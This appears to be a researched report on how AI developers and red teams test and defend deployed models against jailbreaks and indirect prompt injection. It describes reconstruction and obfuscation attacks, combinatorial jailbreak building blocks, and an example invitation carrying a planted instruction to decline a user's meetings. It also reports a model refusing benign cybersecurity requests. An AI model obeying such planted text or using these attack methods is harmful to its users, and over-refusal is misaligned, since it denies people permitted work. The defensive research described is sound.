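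The difficulty of meeting that target depends on the repair time. If each jailbreak stays usable for three days, a target of one day in ten allows a new one about every 30 days, and one day in five allows one about every 15. Anthropic presents the estimate as an expectation and gives no calculation for it.

Most of the evidence that jailbreaks are hard to discover comes from the February challenge. The four people who got answers to all eight questions each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even with seven answers, a person needed at least three more hours to get the eighth, so a jailbreak that worked on some questions did not automatically work on the next.

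But the classifiers Anthropic was deploying were smaller than those in the challenge, and it had set them to produce fewer false positives. Either change could make them weaker. In automated tests, the new classifiers blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from earlier bug-bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. They also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that combined biology questions with known jailbreaks. Both tests used known attacks, so they don't measure how long a person would need to find a new one.

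Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. In the challenge, passing answers usually contained fewer of the expected details than a helpful-only model's answers. On one question they scored 6.0 points against 9.6, though on another they scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. Participants also moved on as soon as they passed, so the scores don't show the best answers their jailbreaks could have obtained.

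Anthropic tested the same idea more directly in a small trial. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, one had a helpful-only model, and one had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the others. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though technical problems meant it got three days instead of two. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic says the result should not be assumed to hold for other jailbreaks.

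To test repair, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's red-teaming and split them by date. It trained a classifier on the earlier half, plus variants that a language model generated using Peng and colleagues' method. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench because the later prompts came from people who kept inventing attacks, rather than from variations the researchers chose. However, those people were attacking the old classifier and had no chance to adapt to the new one.

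Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took one to two hours, though deploying the new classifier could take days. The update also raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, which Anthropic thought it could fix with more harmless examples. A provider that repairs many jailbreaks this way could make the model steadily less useful to biologists. Anthropic later revised its biology rules partly to undo such effects.

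### Where the argument is weakest

Anthropic considers several other ways to get sustained help and calls them all unlikely. An attacker would have to find a private jailbreak well before bounty hunters, red teams and people who post jailbreaks publicly. A black-market seller would need every customer to keep quiet, even though any of them could claim the bounty. Both arguments assume that other people will find the same weakness, but they may find different ones, and fixing one may leave another open. Anthropic's best reply is that training against one class of jailbreak can also protect against classes the classifier has never seen, as its automated tests suggested.

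The argument also depends on how long an attacker needs the model. Access one day in ten is not much to someone who needs steady advice for two months, but it still adds up to six days. A patient attacker could save up dozens of questions to ask while a jailbreak works. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a useful plan from brief access and then carry it out without the model. It left such threats out of its main analysis because it thinks people working for weeks would benefit far more from continuing advice. The classifiers should reduce this risk too, but the company says it has less assurance there.

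Outsiders had limited means of checking this. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report, keeping internal the details of its threat models and its account of how safeguards work when another company hosts the model. It promised to reassess the argument at least once a year. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken the argument, the executive responsible for the policy would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

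### OpenAI's biology safeguards

OpenAI was preparing for the same threshold and announced extra protections that June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Its head of safety systems publicly set a higher bar than Anthropic had. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he said that "we basically need, like, near perfection" and that human monitoring had to catch whatever automated detection missed.

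The new stack went into service in July with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided to treat it as if it could. *Risky Business*, from the nuclear and biological security nonprofit NTI, called this classification a significant step.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a threat model close to Anthropic's, in which a novice needs the model's help for weeks or months. Before launch, OpenAI also added protections against experts who want help modifying a known threat.

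OpenAI wrote a taxonomy instead of a constitution, dividing biological content into categories by risk. The weaponisation category covers help that has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing, modifying or spreading a biological agent, and low-risk dual use covers general explanations. OpenAI trained the model to refuse weaponisation requests and to give no detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics.

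The monitoring had two stages from the start. A fast classifier identified messages about biology, and a slower reasoning model then classified the biological content under the taxonomy and determined whether the user could see it. The monitor covered all of the agent's traffic, including what the model sent to outside tools. Anthropic's classifiers at the time ran in full on every exchange, whereas OpenAI ran the slower model only on biological content.

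The fast classifier found 96.0% of the biology-related content in a test set that resembled ordinary traffic. On a deliberately difficult set, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked, and 35.3% of its flags were false positives. The difficult set contained far more borderline material than real traffic does, so these figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.38%, which measures the effect on users as a whole.

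OpenAI's red-teaming used more subject experts than Anthropic's. Sixteen people with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's risk threshold. OpenAI says it fixed those weaknesses or decided after review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours on the system and found three ways past some of the layers, but none past all of them. It warned that the stack relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

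A separate study tested whether novices could learn anything dangerous from the protected model. Participants took one-hour quizzes about two biological threats, with and without its help. Average scores with and without the model were 50.5% and 44.7% on one quiz, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, and the results are good evidence against one, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit. OpenAI cites the study as its reason for thinking that people are unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from individually harmless answers across several sessions, but a one-hour quiz barely tests this.

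OpenAI's argument relied more on account enforcement than Anthropic's did. OpenAI reasoned that anyone developing a universal jailbreak would set off many alarms and lose their account before finishing it. To test this, it sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal review process. The system queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. The test showed that the process could catch people who attack openly from one account, but not whether it could catch someone who spreads the work over many accounts.

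In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes months of testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering the monitor, much like the software error in Anthropic's bug bounty. By the end, the institute found that universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and that developing them triggered many flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so the conclusion that a real attacker would be banned before succeeding was an inference from the number of flags.

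When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it extended the stack to the API, which other companies use to build products on its models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) says the company screened biological content even for customers with zero data retention agreements. OpenAI could also hold back an answer to a flagged user until the monitor had approved it. Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks through the API and reported 46. Only three contained specific information that OpenAI considered useful for a weapon, and it says the monitor would have blocked those. OpenAI used the same monitor as for ChatGPT agent and did not evaluate it again.

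In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong judged the refusal training and the monitor only moderately robust and thought that sophisticated users might do better than the test figures imply. OpenAI expected that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release. Both companies therefore relied on the claim that a jailbreak would be hard to find and that they would notice and fix it before an attacker could finish a long project.

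### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes two general weaknesses that Anthropic's researchers found as they kept attacking their own classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, where each looks harmless, and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the question. Both attacks work because one classifier saw only the prompt and the other saw only the answer.

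Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but two attacks of these kinds reduced its accuracy to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could develop further versions that weakened the model less.

The researchers addressed this with an exchange classifier, which continuously evaluates the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. A coded answer is much easier to recognise alongside the prompt that set up the code. They found that their existing input classifier could already do this without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier and now had to process every answer too, so the safeguards used 50% more compute.

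### Cheap checks first

To reduce compute, the researchers first put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It used about a third as much compute and passed on roughly 10% of the traffic. Since it could only escalate an exchange, not refuse it, they could make it very sensitive without annoying users. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cascade cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to read all the traffic.

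They then replaced it with a probe. At each token, the probe multiplies the main model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

A detector this simple is prone to false alarms, so the researchers changed its training in two ways. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from blocking an answer. They also changed how much each position counts. When two conversations begin with the same harmless passage and only one later turns harmful, a probe trained with equal weights learns to give the shared beginning an intermediate score. The new training gives each position *t* a weight proportional to exp(z_t / τ), where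 z_t is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ, so positions with high scores dominate. The probe is then penalized very little for giving a harmless beginning a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe nearly matched a classifier that uses much more compute, and the two together did better than either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also says that internal signals are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final answer. But the exchanges came from people attacking other systems, so the comparison does not measure how well the probe alone withstands someone trying to fool it. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

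In the final system, the probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second-stage classifier. The system then decides based on a weighted combination of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. A strong signal from either can therefore outweigh a weak opposing signal from the other, whereas in a plain cascade only the second stage's score determines the decision.

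### What the new figures support

The table compares the systems that *Constitutional Classifiers++* evaluates. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Cost relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
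| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The best-supported result is the reduction in extra computation, which makes it practical to check every exchange. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if it guarded Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version guarding an older model.

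The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the sample of 5,000 conversations in which the increase was not statistically significant. Compared with the old design in the table, which the researchers had retrained and recalibrated, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two intermediate ones. Its refusal rate was measured in a shadow deployment, where classifiers score real requests without affecting the replies. The deployment covered a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026.

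The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because it rests on very few successful attacks. If the final system were as vulnerable as the old design, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and by chance they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The same calculation for the exchange classifier gives about 21%. These percentages are rough, because Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty payments between tests, and an attacker's queries are not independent of each other.

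Other measures suggest improvement. Testers found four jailbreaks of the old design that answered all eight questions at half the normal detail, and these took an average of 27 hours' work. The exchange classifier had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours. Testers found no such jailbreaks in an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, though they found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

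Confidence in that result should depend on who was attacking. Participants in the bug bounty had also failed to find a jailbreak of the two-stage cascade that drew answers to every question as detailed as an unprotected model's. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

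## 2025 to mid-2026: how red teams test a stack and what a break costs

Bounty participants and expert red-teamers attacked the same two-stage cascade and got different results. The result of any test of a deployment stack depends on who attacks it, how much time and access they have, which questions they ask, how the answers are graded, and how many answers an attack must obtain to count as universal.

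### How a test is designed

Some testers know more than a real attacker would. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6, its staff could read the monitor's reasoning, so the time they needed is a poor guide to how long an outsider would need. But a failure by such well-informed testers would have been stronger evidence that the system was secure than a failure by outsiders. Bounty participants usually know less. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix weaknesses before the public can exploit them, though the released version may differ from the one participants attacked.

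A bounty attracts many people with different ideas. An expert team is smaller, but it can work full-time and build its own tools. Automated tests can run thousands of attacks on every new model under the same conditions, so they are the easiest way to compare companies. However, they cover only the kinds of attack their developers included.

Red teams also need to choose their questions carefully, because if a question is harmful only when the user states a bad purpose, an attacker can leave the purpose out. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), gives the example of someone asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. Without the stated intention, this is an ordinary question about getting a gun. Half of the report's 360 attacker goals, or harmful requests, are therefore technical requests with little legitimate use however the user words them. The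 other half are less technical but openly malicious. There are 72 goals in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Two subject experts reviewed each technical goal. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous methods overlap more with ordinary industry.

People can grade a few hundred answers by hand, but a large automated test needs software. Timm and colleagues had the model GPT-5.4-mini score each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the goal, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. They counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 for detail. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand, and the automated grading matched 89% of their labels. It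 counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and 23.6% of the successful ones as failures.

Those misses matter because the leaderboard requires an attack to succeed on 75% of a domain's goals. If the software misses 23.6% of successes regardless of the attack, an attack must actually work on about 98% of the goals to score 75% on average. In biology the software missed a third of successes, so even a perfect attack would average only about 67%. The miss rate probably varies between attacks, since the leaderboard lists ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. But its counts are probably still too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

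Testers also use different definitions of "universal". Anthropic's bounty announcement describes a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently "across many topics", and its first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers required answers to all ten questions. The leaderboard requires 75% of the goals in one domain. Suppose an attack has an independent 80% chance of working on each question and gets one try at each. It would reach 75% of 72 goals almost 90% of the time, but it would get all ten answers only about 11% of the time.

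### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks targeted biological misuse and worked about equally well.

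The comparison uses only one test of each system, so an expert's lucky idea or bad day could have affected the result, but luck is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. Part of the gap exists because the earlier system's developer had not fixed a known weakness. The hours may also understate the improvement, because the institute's attackers were getting better at the same time. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute researcher Davies, describes attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improved.

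The progress was mostly in biology. Davies reports that breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also says that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. The institute suggests that biology is better defended because companies sometimes build monitors for only one kind of misuse, and because subjects with fewer harmless uses are easier to block.

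More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in success rates. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards.

The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It says the forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. It also expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack. The times are therefore a good estimate for a skilled attacker, but they understate how long a novice would need unless a skilled attacker publishes the jailbreak.

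### The tests before Claude Fable 5's launch

Anthropic commissioned more varied tests before it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, so most of the published results concern cyberattacks. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them.

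Anthropic then used an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns and could go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks.

The table lists the outside tests that SC Media describes.

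| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, and two that worked on single, simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours trying to create ransomware, using Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | No success |
| An unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreak techniques, one message at a time | No harmful answer |
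| Trajectory Labs | Five days with custom software, using Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards | An exploit for a Firefox vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days on the final version | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, later extended to several steps of tool use |

The institute did not get the model to complete a long attack from start to finish. It called its results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by the time taken, because it had to adapt its methods in a short testing period.

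Suppose participants in the public bounty find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000r), which falls below 5% once *r* exceeds about 0.003, or one jailbreak every 333 hours. So if such jailbreaks exist, this group would probably need more than 330 hours on average to find one. This estimate does not apply to a more skilled group. The institute's experts found a jailbreak in a few hours, though it may not have been universal.

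Safeguards can also do well in these tests by blocking too much. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher who said that Fable 5 rejected any request loosely related to cybersecurity, even one to read a blog post. Another researcher said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal.

Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute without an agreed definition of a jailbreak.

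Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in the successor, Fable 5.1. The UK institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of the same model for vetted users, before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

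### Four companies, the same attacks

These results are hard to compare across companies because each developer chose its own questions, testers and thresholds. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same attacks. The testers sent the attacks through each company's API, which tested the provider's filters as well as the model.

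Timm and colleagues assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for instance inside a fictional document
- 21 additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 transformations, which encode the text or turn it into an image
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the first answer

Each attack combines one core strategy with any number of additions and at most one transformation and one follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. Most of the ideas came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The researchers usually rewrote the published prompts, because providers often block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. The test is therefore harder to pass than a replay of old prompts, though it still uses mostly familiar techniques.

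They generated 1,000 attacks by choosing building blocks at random. One experienced red-teamer built another 500 from combinations that tend to work in practice. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly.

Trying all 1,500 attacks with all 360 goals on four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts, so the researchers filtered the attacks in stages. They first ran every attack on eight goals from each domain, which took 240,000 prompts before follow-ups. An attack advanced for a particular model and domain if it worked on at least four of the eight goals. The researchers then tested the remaining attacks on 24 different goals, and ran those that worked on at least half of them on all 72 goals in the domain. The first stage loses few good attacks, since one that works 75% of the time would fail it less than 3% of the time.

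| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average spent per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Much of the expert's advantage came from leaving out building blocks that did little or weakened an attack. The expert did not seem to uncover new kinds of weakness, since the combinations of model and domain ranked almost identically by success rate under random and expert-guided attacks.

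The zeros are probably not due to the grader missing successful attacks. Timm and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attack that the grader had missed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in the full test.

No attack was universal in biology on any of the four models, and filters may be part of the reason. When the researchers sent the goals without a jailbreak, Google's API blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini answered, but none of the cyber requests, and Gemini had universal jailbreaks in cyber. Grok 4.5 showed a similar contrast between the two domains. Anthropic's API blocked every request in every domain. OpenAI's API blocked less than 12% of the chemistry and explosives requests, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreaks in those domains. Its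 protection there must have come mainly from the model's refusals or from later checks.

Without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical goals at least once in ten tries. None of the other models did so for more than one goal.

### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The averages of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are what FAR.AI spent on the random search against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 (63 times $58) and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 times $278). FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for cyberattacks alone on Grok 4.5. It also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report counts any attack that is universal in one domain, and it found none for biology.

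These averages are not quite what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to make sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also model someone who goes through the attacks in random order. This person tries each attack on 8 requests, discards it if it works on fewer than half, tests the survivors on about 100 requests, and stops at the first one that passes. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is:

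cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, and *s* is the average chance that an attack passes the short test. The part in square brackets is the average number of attempts spent on each attack. *V* is the number of attacks in the pool. *W* is the sum of every attack's chance of passing both tests, which is roughly the number of working attacks in the pool. The attacker must therefore go through *V* / *W* attacks to find one that works.

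The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. The attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting an attack that really works only 75% of the time, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time:

[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103

*D* raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other. The overlap between two attacks is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number of distinct blocks they use between them. Two equally good attacks with an overlap of 0.5 count as 1.33 attacks instead of 2, so *D* is 1.5. This correction reflects a judgement about how exposed a model is, since similar attacks are no harder to find than different ones in a random search through a fixed pool.

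Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of attacks pass the short test, and 20 attacks in a pool of 1,000 work. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack, costing 35 cents, and goes through 50 attacks, for a total of $17.50. If *D* is 1.5, the estimate rises to about $26.

With the real data, the estimates outside biology are $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and roughly $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues also varied the other settings, which changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models.

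If no attack works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, but a search can miss a rare jailbreak by chance. As with the Fable 5 bounty, if a pool of this size would contain *W* working attacks on average, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−W), which is 5% when *W* is 3.0. Timm and colleagues put that value into the formula and get $14,200. If a jailbreak cost much less than this to find, their search would probably have found one. A higher cost would also fit the result, so the figure is only a lower bound.

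Every model and domain without a universal jailbreak has the same reported bound, even though the formula includes each model's price. The bound therefore cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better protected in biology than Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than 100-fold difference compares this lower bound with the $58 average, which is a different measure. When both figures use the modelled attacker, the bound is about 70 to 140 times the cost for Grok 4.5 outside biology and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences are still large, and because the bound is a minimum, the true ones could be larger.

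### A minimum standard and its limits

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on the test. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of the building blocks reliably obtains usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues recommend testing jailbreaks in combination, monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, filtering inputs and outputs in the context of the whole conversation, and training the model to put developers' instructions above users'. Other companies already use such defences, so a developer has little excuse for failing the standard.

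FAR.AI argues that all frontier models need to meet this minimum standard because an attacker refused by one model can try another. It suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. Passing the test is only limited evidence of security, mainly because the test leaves out attacks that adapt to their target. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but would have cost too much to run across so many attacks and goals. In February 2026, the UK institute reported that an automated attack had succeeded against deployed safeguards, and Timm and colleagues list that attack among the methods they left out.

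The dollar figures are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts. A skilled person who adapts to the target might find a jailbreak for less than $14,200, since a few days of expert work could cost less than that.

The leaderboard doesn't penalize blocking harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, presents a newer index that counts both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests as errors. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

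FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has some newer results. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt works. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical misuse on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 49 on Astra. One success is a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak, so these percentages cannot be compared with FAR.AI's counts.

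### Whether a jailbroken model keeps its abilities

FAR.AI's grading checks that an answer is specific and relevant, but not that it is correct. A complicated jailbreak might distract the model and make its answers worse, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. Anthropic used this effect as part of its argument for the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that this argument was weakening (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*).

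Most of the jailbreaks came from bug bounties and expert red-teamers. Nineteen disguised the text with a code, and the other nine used methods such as role-play. The researchers applied each one to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks so they could check the answers. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, since a real attacker would look for the most effective wording.

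The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from the coded jailbreaks, because the stronger models could decode messages that Haiku 4.5 could not. Longer jailbreaks generally lowered scores more.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a jailbreak could get past deployed classifiers without making the model much worse. Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current classifier. Of those that often did, some reduced the model's performance by about a third, but one reduced it by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on a jailbreak weakening a frontier model unless they have tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

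Timm and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, and so as a reason not to worry much about leaving accuracy out of their test. This somewhat overstates the results. All five models were versions of Claude, and choosing the right answer to a harmless question is easier than writing a correct plan for a weapon. Jailbreaks also did more damage on questions that needed reasoning, with an average loss across all the models of 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training a longer, agentic biology task, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%.

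## 2025 to 2026: securing models that act through tools

Most of those tests measured whether a user could get a harmful answer out of a model. When a model reads email and web pages and acts on them, people without an account with the provider can also try to control it by putting instructions in what it reads.

### Why a content filter is not enough

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever its tools fetch as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it has learned to, and it does so imperfectly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that indirect prompt injection works at root because current models don't reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data.

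Suppose Maya asks her assistant to summarise an invitation to tomorrow's meeting. The sender works outside her company and has ended the description with a line telling AI assistants to decline all the recipient's Friday meetings. When the assistant fetches the invitation, that line enters the same input sequence as Maya's request. If the model treats the line as an instruction, its next tool call declines the meetings. Maya gets her summary and may not notice the declined meetings until Friday.

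A filter for dangerous content would not block this instruction, because Maya could reasonably have typed it herself. Shi and colleagues point out that even a model that never produces forbidden content could follow it. The instruction is a problem because it came from someone with no authority over Maya's calendar, so the defence has to consider where an instruction came from and what it would do.

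### What the protections do, and what they cost the user

The most dependable protection is to give the assistant few permissions. If it has read-only access to the calendar, it cannot decline a meeting even if the model is tricked into trying. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that agents get only the access a task requires, and that application code check every tool call against the user's authorisation. The tool-call check would not help Maya by itself, because she is allowed to decline her own meetings. The assistant's permissions have to be narrower than hers, so she must grant it more access whenever she wants something rescheduled.

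A sandbox would stop the assistant from following a planted instruction to send Maya's notes to an unfamiliar server, but it would not protect Friday's meetings, because the assistant needs its connection to the calendar. Sandboxing also makes legitimate tasks fail when they need a website or file outside the boundary.

Requiring confirmation would probably save Maya's meetings, because she would see that something was wrong if the assistant had to ask before declining four of them. TechRepublic recommends human approval for payments, data exports, destructive operations and any use of credentials. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and Fortune (2025) described a "Watch Mode" intended to keep users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. These measures take up the user's time, and they weaken with use because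 someone who has already approved thirty routine actions in a day may not read the next request.

Developers can also try to separate trusted from untrusted text. In a method called spotlighting, they insert markers throughout the fetched text and tell the model not to trust instructions between them. Shi and colleagues found that this was only marginally successful on Gemini 2.0. A plain warning not to reveal private information worked much better when they placed it after the fetched text. However, the warning interferes when a user wants the assistant to give a passport number to a travel agent.

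A stricter version gives a second model Maya's request and the assistant's response, but not the invitation. Declining four meetings is an implausible response to a request for a summary, so the second model can flag it without processing the attacker's text. This check adds computation and would work less well when a user wants the assistant to follow a document, such as a colleague's checklist. Similar classifiers had middling results in Google's tests.

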